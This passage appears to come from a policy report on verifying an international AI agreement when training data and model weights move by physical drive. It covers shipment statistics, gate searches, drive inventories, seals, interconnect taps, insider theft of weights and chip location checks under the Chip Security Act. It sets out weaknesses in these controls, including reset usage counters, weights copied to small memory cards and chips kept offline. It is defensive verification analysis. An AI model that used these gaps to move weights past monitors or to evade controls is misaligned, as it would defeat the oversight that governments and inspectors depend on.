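In the example, each of the two drives carries half the corpus, or 66 TB, which takes 6.1 hours to write and 2.6 hours to read at the speeds given earlier. After one delivery, a new drive would show about 66 TB written, 66 TB read and nine hours of use. If the site then trained directly from the drive for 90 days, the hours of use would rise above 2,100. After ten deliveries of this size, a drive would show about 660 TB written. An inspector could use these counts to calculate the most data a drive could have carried, and to tell a lightly used drive from one that has spent years in a server.

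The counts don't include file names, places or calendar dates. They are also running totals, so 660 TB could come from ten deliveries or from a few months of ordinary storage use. Deleted files may be unrecoverable. A hard disk often keeps a deleted file until new data overwrites it, but a solid-state drive usually clears the space soon after deletion.

Computers keep records that can be matched to a drive. Windows, for example, stores the serial numbers of USB drives plugged into the computer, with the times of the first and last connection. An investigator who has both the drive and the computer can place the drive in a particular building on a particular day. If the investigator has only the drive, its serial number can be used to trace the maker and perhaps the buyer.

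Someone can also falsify a drive's usage counters. In early 2025, buyers in Germany and elsewhere discovered that Seagate hard disks sold as new had already run for tens of thousands of hours. Sellers had reset the standard counters, but a separate log in Seagate's disks still held the true figures. Before relying on a drive's counters, an inspector should therefore compare them with the maker's log and sales date.

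### Dogs that smell storage devices

Police can also use dogs to search for the drives themselves. In 2007 two Labradors named Lucky and Flo, which the American film industry had trained to smell the plastic in optical discs, helped Malaysian officials find about a million pirated discs. A few years later a chemist at Connecticut's state forensic laboratory identified triphenylphosphine oxide as a compound common to the circuit boards of modern storage devices, and trainers then taught dogs to recognise its smell.

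The best-known success came in 2015, when police searched the Indiana home of Jared Fogle, who had advertised the Subway sandwich chain for years. A Labrador named Bear found a USB drive that officers had missed. Fogle later pleaded guilty to child pornography and sex offences.

Dogs like Bear work at close range, in a room, a vehicle or a row of bags, so someone must first choose where to search. They could not check every parcel in a country. China's delivery companies handled more than 170 billion parcels in 2024, or about 466 million a day. A dog that checked one parcel every five seconds for four hours a day would check 2,880, so checking them all would take more than 160,000 dogs.

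A dog also can't tell a drive holding training data from other devices with circuit boards by smell. Phones, laptops and memory cards contain the same kinds of material, and a full drive smells like an empty one. A dog would be nearly useless in a server hall or at a loading dock where hardware arrives every day. It would help more at the entrance to an area where electronics are banned, because any alert there would be a reason to search.

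### The courier who led to bin Laden

The search for Osama bin Laden is the usual example of a courier giving away a hiding place that had no network link. From about 2005, the al-Qaeda leader lived in a walled house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, with no telephone or internet line. American officials told the Associated Press in 2011 that he saved messages to a flash drive, which a courier took to a distant internet café. The courier emailed the messages and brought the replies back on the drive.

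American intelligence found Osama bin Laden's house by finding his courier. By 2002 the CIA had information about the courier, known as Abu Ahmed al-Kuwaiti, from prisoners, foreign intelligence services and intercepted communications. Analysts worked out his real name around 2007. In 2010 they intercepted his phone calls, and that August agents followed his car to the house. The Senate Intelligence Committee and the CIA later disagreed about how much the CIA's harsh interrogations had contributed, but both described years of work with several kinds of source.

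Even after the house was found, the estimates President Obama heard of the chance that bin Laden was inside ranged from about 40% to 95%. The flash drives had not helped investigators find the house and became useful only after the raid in May 2011, when American forces took about 100 of them, along with computers. The drives held years of correspondence. In 2017 the CIA released nearly 470,000 files from the seized material.

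The case shows that a courier can link a place with no network to people who use one. This courier was easier to find than one serving a training site would be, for several reasons. He went back and forth for years, while a pretraining corpus can arrive in one delivery. A site that sent answers out for human rating or took in frequent updates would be more exposed, since the ten rounds of rating described earlier would mean 20 trips. Bin Laden was also a fugitive who relied on a few trusted men whom prisoners could name. A state can use its official courier service, whose staff make many other trips, and a foreign agency may have nobody in custody who knows which trip matters.

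In other ways a training site is much easier to find than bin Laden was. A large cluster uses far more power and gives off far more heat than a house for a few families, and it takes many people to build and run. Searchers might find the building without ever identifying a courier.

The largest difference from the search for bin Laden is time. The CIA took about eight years to get from learning his courier's alias to finding the house, and bin Laden was still there. A 90-day training run would have ended long before a search of that length finished, and a courier could already have taken the weights elsewhere.

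## Can inspectors detect or control these shipments?

Inspectors probably couldn't find a covert site from drive deliveries alone, because too many ordinary shipments look the same. At a declared site they could control most, but not all, of what passes through the gate, because a finished model now fits on a memory card smaller than a coin. For both kinds of site, AI chips are easier to count than drives.

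### Why a suspicious parcel proves little

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a country moves 10,000 shipments of bulk storage a year and that 10 of them go to a covert training site. Investigators have the shipping records and a test that picks out suspicious deliveries, perhaps by comparing the capacity shipped with what the recipient's known business would need. The test flags 90% of the shipments that serve the site and 1% of the rest:

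correct flags = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false flags = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

share of flags that are right = 9 ÷ 109 ≈ 8%

More than nine in ten flags are false, even though the test wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary shipments. This is because that 1% far outnumbers the shipments that matter. The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate and on how many deliveries the site receives, as these variations on the example show.

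| Shipments that serve the site | Share of ordinary shipments flagged | Flags a year | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 509 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 1% | 109 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 19 | 47% |
| 1 | 1% | 101 | 0.9% |

The last row may be the most realistic for a site that only pretrains a model, because the 132 TB corpus in the middle case fits on two drives and can arrive in one delivery. The 1% false-alarm rate is also optimistic, because cloud companies, film studios, hospitals and universities buy large drives, and nobody seems to have published a test that distinguishes their parcels from a training site's.

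The example also assumes that investigators have records they would mostly lack. Customs files cover only what crosses a border, and the state under suspicion controls most of the custody records inside a country.

### Adding a flag to other evidence

A flag that is right 8% of the time still narrows the search from 10,000 shipments to 109, few enough for analysts to look at each address on satellite images. To combine clues, they can multiply odds:

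odds after a clue = odds before × (chance of the clue at a covert site ÷ chance of it elsewhere)

Before the flag, the odds that a given shipment serves the site are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The flag multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90, which brings them to about 1 to 11. Suppose infrared images would show unexplained heat at 80% of covert sites and 2% of other addresses. Heat at the flagged address would then multiply the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.02, or 40, to about 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%. Without the flag, the probability given the same heat would be only 4%.

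This multiplication works only if the clues are independent, and these two are not. A commercial data center receives many drives and also gives off a lot of heat, so it would match both clues without being covert. If 50 of the 100 false flags were commercial data centers that all ran hot, the share of hot, flagged addresses that were really covert would fall from 78% to about 12%. Analysts would first have to remove known data centers, which a list of declared sites would help them do.

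Shipping records are more useful for checking a lead than for finding one. If a former employee names a building and analysts think the story is 50% likely to be true, a suspicious delivery there in the right month would raise that probability to about 99% on the same assumptions. In practice it would rise less, because compliant data centers also receive drives. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying insiders for verified information and cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which awarded $83 million to three people who had exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch.

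When the evidence is strong enough, inspectors have to visit the site. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand an inspection at short notice, though apparently none ever has. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometers. According to Wasil and colleagues, an AI agreement could allow similar inspections on suspicion. An area search like the one in the test-ban treaty would suit weak clues, because inspectors could search a district without knowing which building to look in.

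### Why verification plans count chips

The leading proposals for verifying an AI agreement barely cover the movement of data. Wasil and colleagues propose that governments search customs data for chips, chip-making equipment and raw materials, and treat a sudden surge of advanced chips into one region as a warning sign. Drives, tapes and other storage media do not appear in any of their ten methods.

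Baker and colleagues want a verifier to account for all large-scale use of AI chips, meaning thousands of chips running for months. They considered tracking electricity or stored data instead, but chose chips because electricity has too many other uses and stored data takes up much less space than chips do.

The difference in physical weight supports this choice. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kg, so a cluster of 5,000 chips weighs roughly 80 tonnes. The training corpus for that cluster fits on two solid-state drives that together weigh a third of a kilogram.

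Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer to track chips from the factory onward. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips, so a verifier could record each one there and check that it stays at a registered location. They expect searching for secret data centers to be less reliable because a state could probably hide one too easily, though they think a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Their plan would start with a large gap, because nobody has centrally tracked the millions of AI chips that already exist.

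One of Scher and Thiergart's reasons for distrusting a search for buildings is weaker when the site is air-gapped. They expect new training methods to let several distant data centers work as one, so each could be small. But those methods exchange results many times a day, which couriers can't do. A covert site with no network link would therefore need all its chips in one building, and searchers have a better chance of finding one large site than several small ones.

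### What a tap on the outside line misses

A network tap on a declared site's external connection would miss training data delivered by van or model weights carried out in a bag. This gap matters most if the agreement requires a model to be tested before it leaves the site, because a single undetected storage drive could defeat that rule.

Searching everyone who leaves is the obvious way to catch drives, and it is feasible because a data center has few exits and not many staff. If 500 people leave each day and each search takes 30 seconds, the searches take about four hours. An airport-style scan would find most drives, but it would be less reliable for smaller devices. Memory cards the size of a fingernail now hold 2 TB, which is almost enough for the middle-case model at 16 bits per parameter and more than enough at 8 bits. Diamond mines have faced the same problem, and De Beers developed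 a low-dose X-ray machine to scan its workers for stolen stones.

To inventory the drives that are supposed to stay on site, inspectors would record each drive's serial number when it arrives and check later that the drive is still there. They would need to check every drive, because one drive can hold the weights many times over, and if one of a site's 10,000 drives is missing, a random check of 500 has only a 5% chance of revealing the loss. At ten seconds a drive, a complete check would take about 28 hours, which a small team could manage every month. The servers could report the serial numbers much faster, but the operator controls the servers and could falsify the reports.

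At Kioxia's rated failure rate for its largest drive, about 35 of 10,000 drives running all year would fail. To keep the count accurate, inspectors would have to watch staff remove and destroy each one. Otherwise, someone could report a working drive as failed and take it off the site with the weights on it. If the rules banned intact drives from leaving the site, any drive that showed up in a scan at the gate would be a violation, whatever was on it.

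An inventory can't reveal an unlisted device, so inspectors would also need to control the places where someone could plug one in. They could seal unused ports and drive slots. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses seals with unique identifiers that show whether anyone has opened a container. Inspectors examine the seals on each visit, and if one is broken, they know that something happened since their last visit, but not what. At a data center, staff would have to break some seals for routine repairs, and an inspector or a camera would need to be there each time.

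Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring the chips with cameras and controlling the site's perimeter so that no one can remove chips unnoticed. Cameras suit this purpose because a server is heavy and its removal leaves a gap in the rack. They are less useful for detecting a drive in someone's pocket, but they could show a person at a server with its cover off, and copying 2 TB takes about five and a half hours at 100 MB/s, a typical speed for a good memory card.

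For incoming data, inspectors could check the contents instead of counting the drives. The operator would declare a list of files with their checksums, and a computer trusted by both sides would recalculate the checksums when the drives arrived. Reading the corpus from its two drives takes less than three hours. Baker and colleagues describe such secure computers, which could take in large amounts of confidential material and release only a short verdict. A match would prove that the data is what the operator declared. Inspectors would have to run further tests to learn whether the data follows the rules, such as a ban on certain biological data.

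### Taps between the chips

Baker and colleagues describe a different use of taps, one that physical shipment does not affect. In their design, taps on the connections between chips inside the cluster copy what the chips send each other. Software then checks whether that traffic matches the work the operator declared.

Even when the corpus is shipped by hand, the chips still have to exchange results at every training step. For the middle-case model, sending one 16-bit number per parameter would take 2.1 TB a step. Over 450,000 steps, the length of the K2 Team's largest run, that adds up to about 945 PB, or 7,000 times the size of the text corpus. The actual traffic depends on how the developer divides the model among the chips, but an undeclared run of this size would be hard to hide from working taps.

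Limits on the same connections would also work regardless of how data arrives. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. Such a group could be used to answer users' questions but would be inefficient as part of a large training run.

Copying a finished model from a server to a drive plugged into it may send nothing over a tapped connection, so the site would still need controls at the gate. Inspectors can also tap only clusters they know about. The technology is not ready either, and Baker and colleagues list the design of the taps, the analysis of what they collect and the trusted computers for that analysis as open problems.

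### The gate at Votkinsk

The closest precedent for monitoring what leaves a facility is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. From July 1988 until May 2001, American inspectors lived next to the missile factory at Votkinsk, Russia, and checked what came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket plant in Magna, Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant.

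The Americans chose Votkinsk because it had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages, and the SS-25 left the factory sealed in a canister that could have held an SS-20. Inspectors measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and could have a few canisters opened each year. From 1990 they also had CargoScan, an X-ray machine that imaged part of the missile through its canister and could show which type was inside. That March the two governments disagreed about how to operate the machine, and the factory shipped some missiles unscanned before the governments reached an agreement.

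Under a missile treaty, resident inspectors worked at a secret military factory for 13 years and used a scanner that let them check a sealed object without learning its whole design. An AI agreement would need both resident inspectors and a similar way to check sealed objects, because developers and governments would want to protect their models and data. The treaty also let inspectors ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but that rule would not work for AI shipments.

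| | SS-20 missile | Solid-state drive |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | About 37 tonnes | 166 grams |
| Length | About 16 meters | 10 centimeters |
| What could carry it out | A railway wagon or a very large truck | One person |
| What an X-ray shows | Which type of missile it is | That it is a drive, but not what it holds |
| What a missed one means | One missile, which still needs a launcher | A copy of the model, which anyone can copy again |

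At Votkinsk, inspectors could let workers and their cars pass. At a data center they would have to search every person, lunch box and toolbox, much as prison or mint guards do. Missiles also had to leave the factory to be useful, so inspectors could compare departures with what the Soviet Union had declared. Very few drives should leave a well-run data center, so its gate should be easier to control than a warehouse's. The loading dock would be much harder to control because new hardware arrives there all the time.

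A later treaty on long-range missiles, START I, also provided for continuous monitoring of certain facilities. Wasil and colleagues cite it as a precedent for stationing inspectors permanently at a data center. START I's successor, New START, relied instead on up to 18 inspections a year. Short visits work for missiles, which can still be counted at the next visit, but someone could remove a copy of the weights in minutes and leave the inventory unchanged.

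### Insiders and copies of the weights

No gate search is certain to find a memory card, so it would help to stop anyone from copying the weights onto one. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways an attacker might steal a model's weights, including getting into networks that have no outside connection and bribing or blackmailing staff. Its main recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can access the weights, and running a programme to detect disloyal insiders.

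Past leaks show why insiders are a concern. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents from a closed military network onto a disc. Harold Martin, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, took secret material home for about 20 years before his arrest in 2016, when investigators seized around 50 TB of data, many times the size of a finished AI model. He worked in buildings with guards, searches and strict rules, but the theft went on for so long partly because he was allowed to be there and to handle such material.

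Air gaps have also failed to keep malicious software out. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached machines with no internet connection by spreading through USB drives. A site that accepts monthly software updates on drives is open to the same kind of attack.

The RAND security measures from Nevo and colleagues are meant to help a developer protect itself from thieves. But in an arms-control inspection, the developer or its government may be the one breaking the rules. An insider-threat programme does little if the director orders the copy, and an operator can switch off monitoring that it runs itself. The measures would still help an honest state by making theft less likely. They could provide evidence against a dishonest state only if inspectors controlled them or both sides ran them together.

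Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of encrypting every copy of the weights so that only approved chips could decrypt it. A drive smuggled off the site would then be useless without those chips, so inspectors would need to watch the chips instead of searching everyone who leaves. However, the suspected state would hold the hardware containing the keys and could examine it for as long as it liked. Baker and colleagues expect current versions of this protection to be hackable, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that better-secured chips would take at least two years.

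### Chips that do not answer

Some proposals would have AI chips report where they are. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the chip's distance:

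maximum distance = 300,000 km per second × delay ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 750 km away, which is consistent with a data center in Kuala Lumpur. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km from Singapore, could not reply in under 30 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip appear farther away by adding delay, but can't make it appear closer than it is.

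*Location Verification for AI Chips* describes this method of locating chips as less precise than GPS but much harder to falsify and relatively cheap to introduce through software. Its weak point is the secret key a chip uses to prove its identity. According to Scher and Thiergart, anyone who extracted the key could have another device respond in the chip's place.

A chip at an air-gapped site can't answer a verifier's queries. If a chip used to reply and then stops, somebody may have moved it to a closed site. A state that avoids the network to hide its data traffic could therefore draw attention to its chips.

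Chips may also fail to respond for innocent reasons. They don't respond while they are in a truck or a warehouse, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that the method offers little visibility at those stages. Chips break, data centers lose their connections and owners retire old equipment. Some lawful customers, such as armed forces and intelligence agencies, deliberately keep their clusters off outside networks.

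As a second illustration, suppose a registry lists a million chips, 2% of them are silent at any time for innocent reasons, and a covert site has taken 5,000. About 25,000 chips would then be silent, a fifth of them at the covert site. That is a higher share than the 8% for parcels, but the bigger advantage is that every silent chip has a serial number and a registered buyer, so the verifier knows whom to ask and what the owner should be able to show. If a warehouse operator reports holding 2,000 unsold chips, an inspector can count them.

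IAPS suggests using delay checks as a first screen and following up anomalies by video or with a visit. It warns that an operator could stage a video, possibly with AI-generated footage. A visit can distinguish an owner who keeps the chips at an air-gapped site from one who has sent them elsewhere, because only the first can show them to inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach.

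Timing is another reason to monitor chips rather than parcels. If a 90-day training run began when the chips went offline, and the chips had to reply once a month, a verifier would notice the missing replies with about two months of the run left. Yearly checks would often come after the run had ended.

The method fails for chips that were never required to reply, and a state could use chips made before the requirement or in its own factories. Inspectors can treat a missing reply as a warning sign only if a registry lists the chip as one that should reply.

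### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad, was not yet law in early December 2026. Members introduced it in the House on May 15, 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, Eastland reports. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law.

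The bill would give the Commerce Department a choice of mechanisms, so it would not necessarily require chips to respond to signals. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March text, which lists periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site as one option. The department would have up to a year to impose a requirement on chips sent abroad. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced and that a customer who knows the date could move things before the auditors come. Her objection is sound, since inspectors in other fields use short-notice visits for this reason.

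Audits would suit customers whose chips can't reply. If the department accepted audits in place of signals from the chips, a lawful air-gapped site could stay disconnected. A chip's failure to reply would then not by itself break the rules, and the evidence would be whether auditors found the chips.

The technology seems less of an obstacle than the industry has claimed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

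On November 30 Nvidia said it would require some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for identifying and locating chips. The software already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, the only one of these measures that would clearly work at a site with no network connection.

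Even if Congress passes it, the Chip Security Act would be a weak tool for checking compliance with an international agreement. It aims to stop chips from reaching countries such as China, and the US government would receive the results. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, so China could not use it to check on American developers. It also would not cover the AI chips that China makes itself.

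The bill would let officials locate chips but not switch them off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. If chips stopped working without a valid licence, a covert site could no longer avoid oversight by staying offline. A lawful air-gapped site would need its licences delivered by hand, and an inspector could bring them and count the chips on the same visit.
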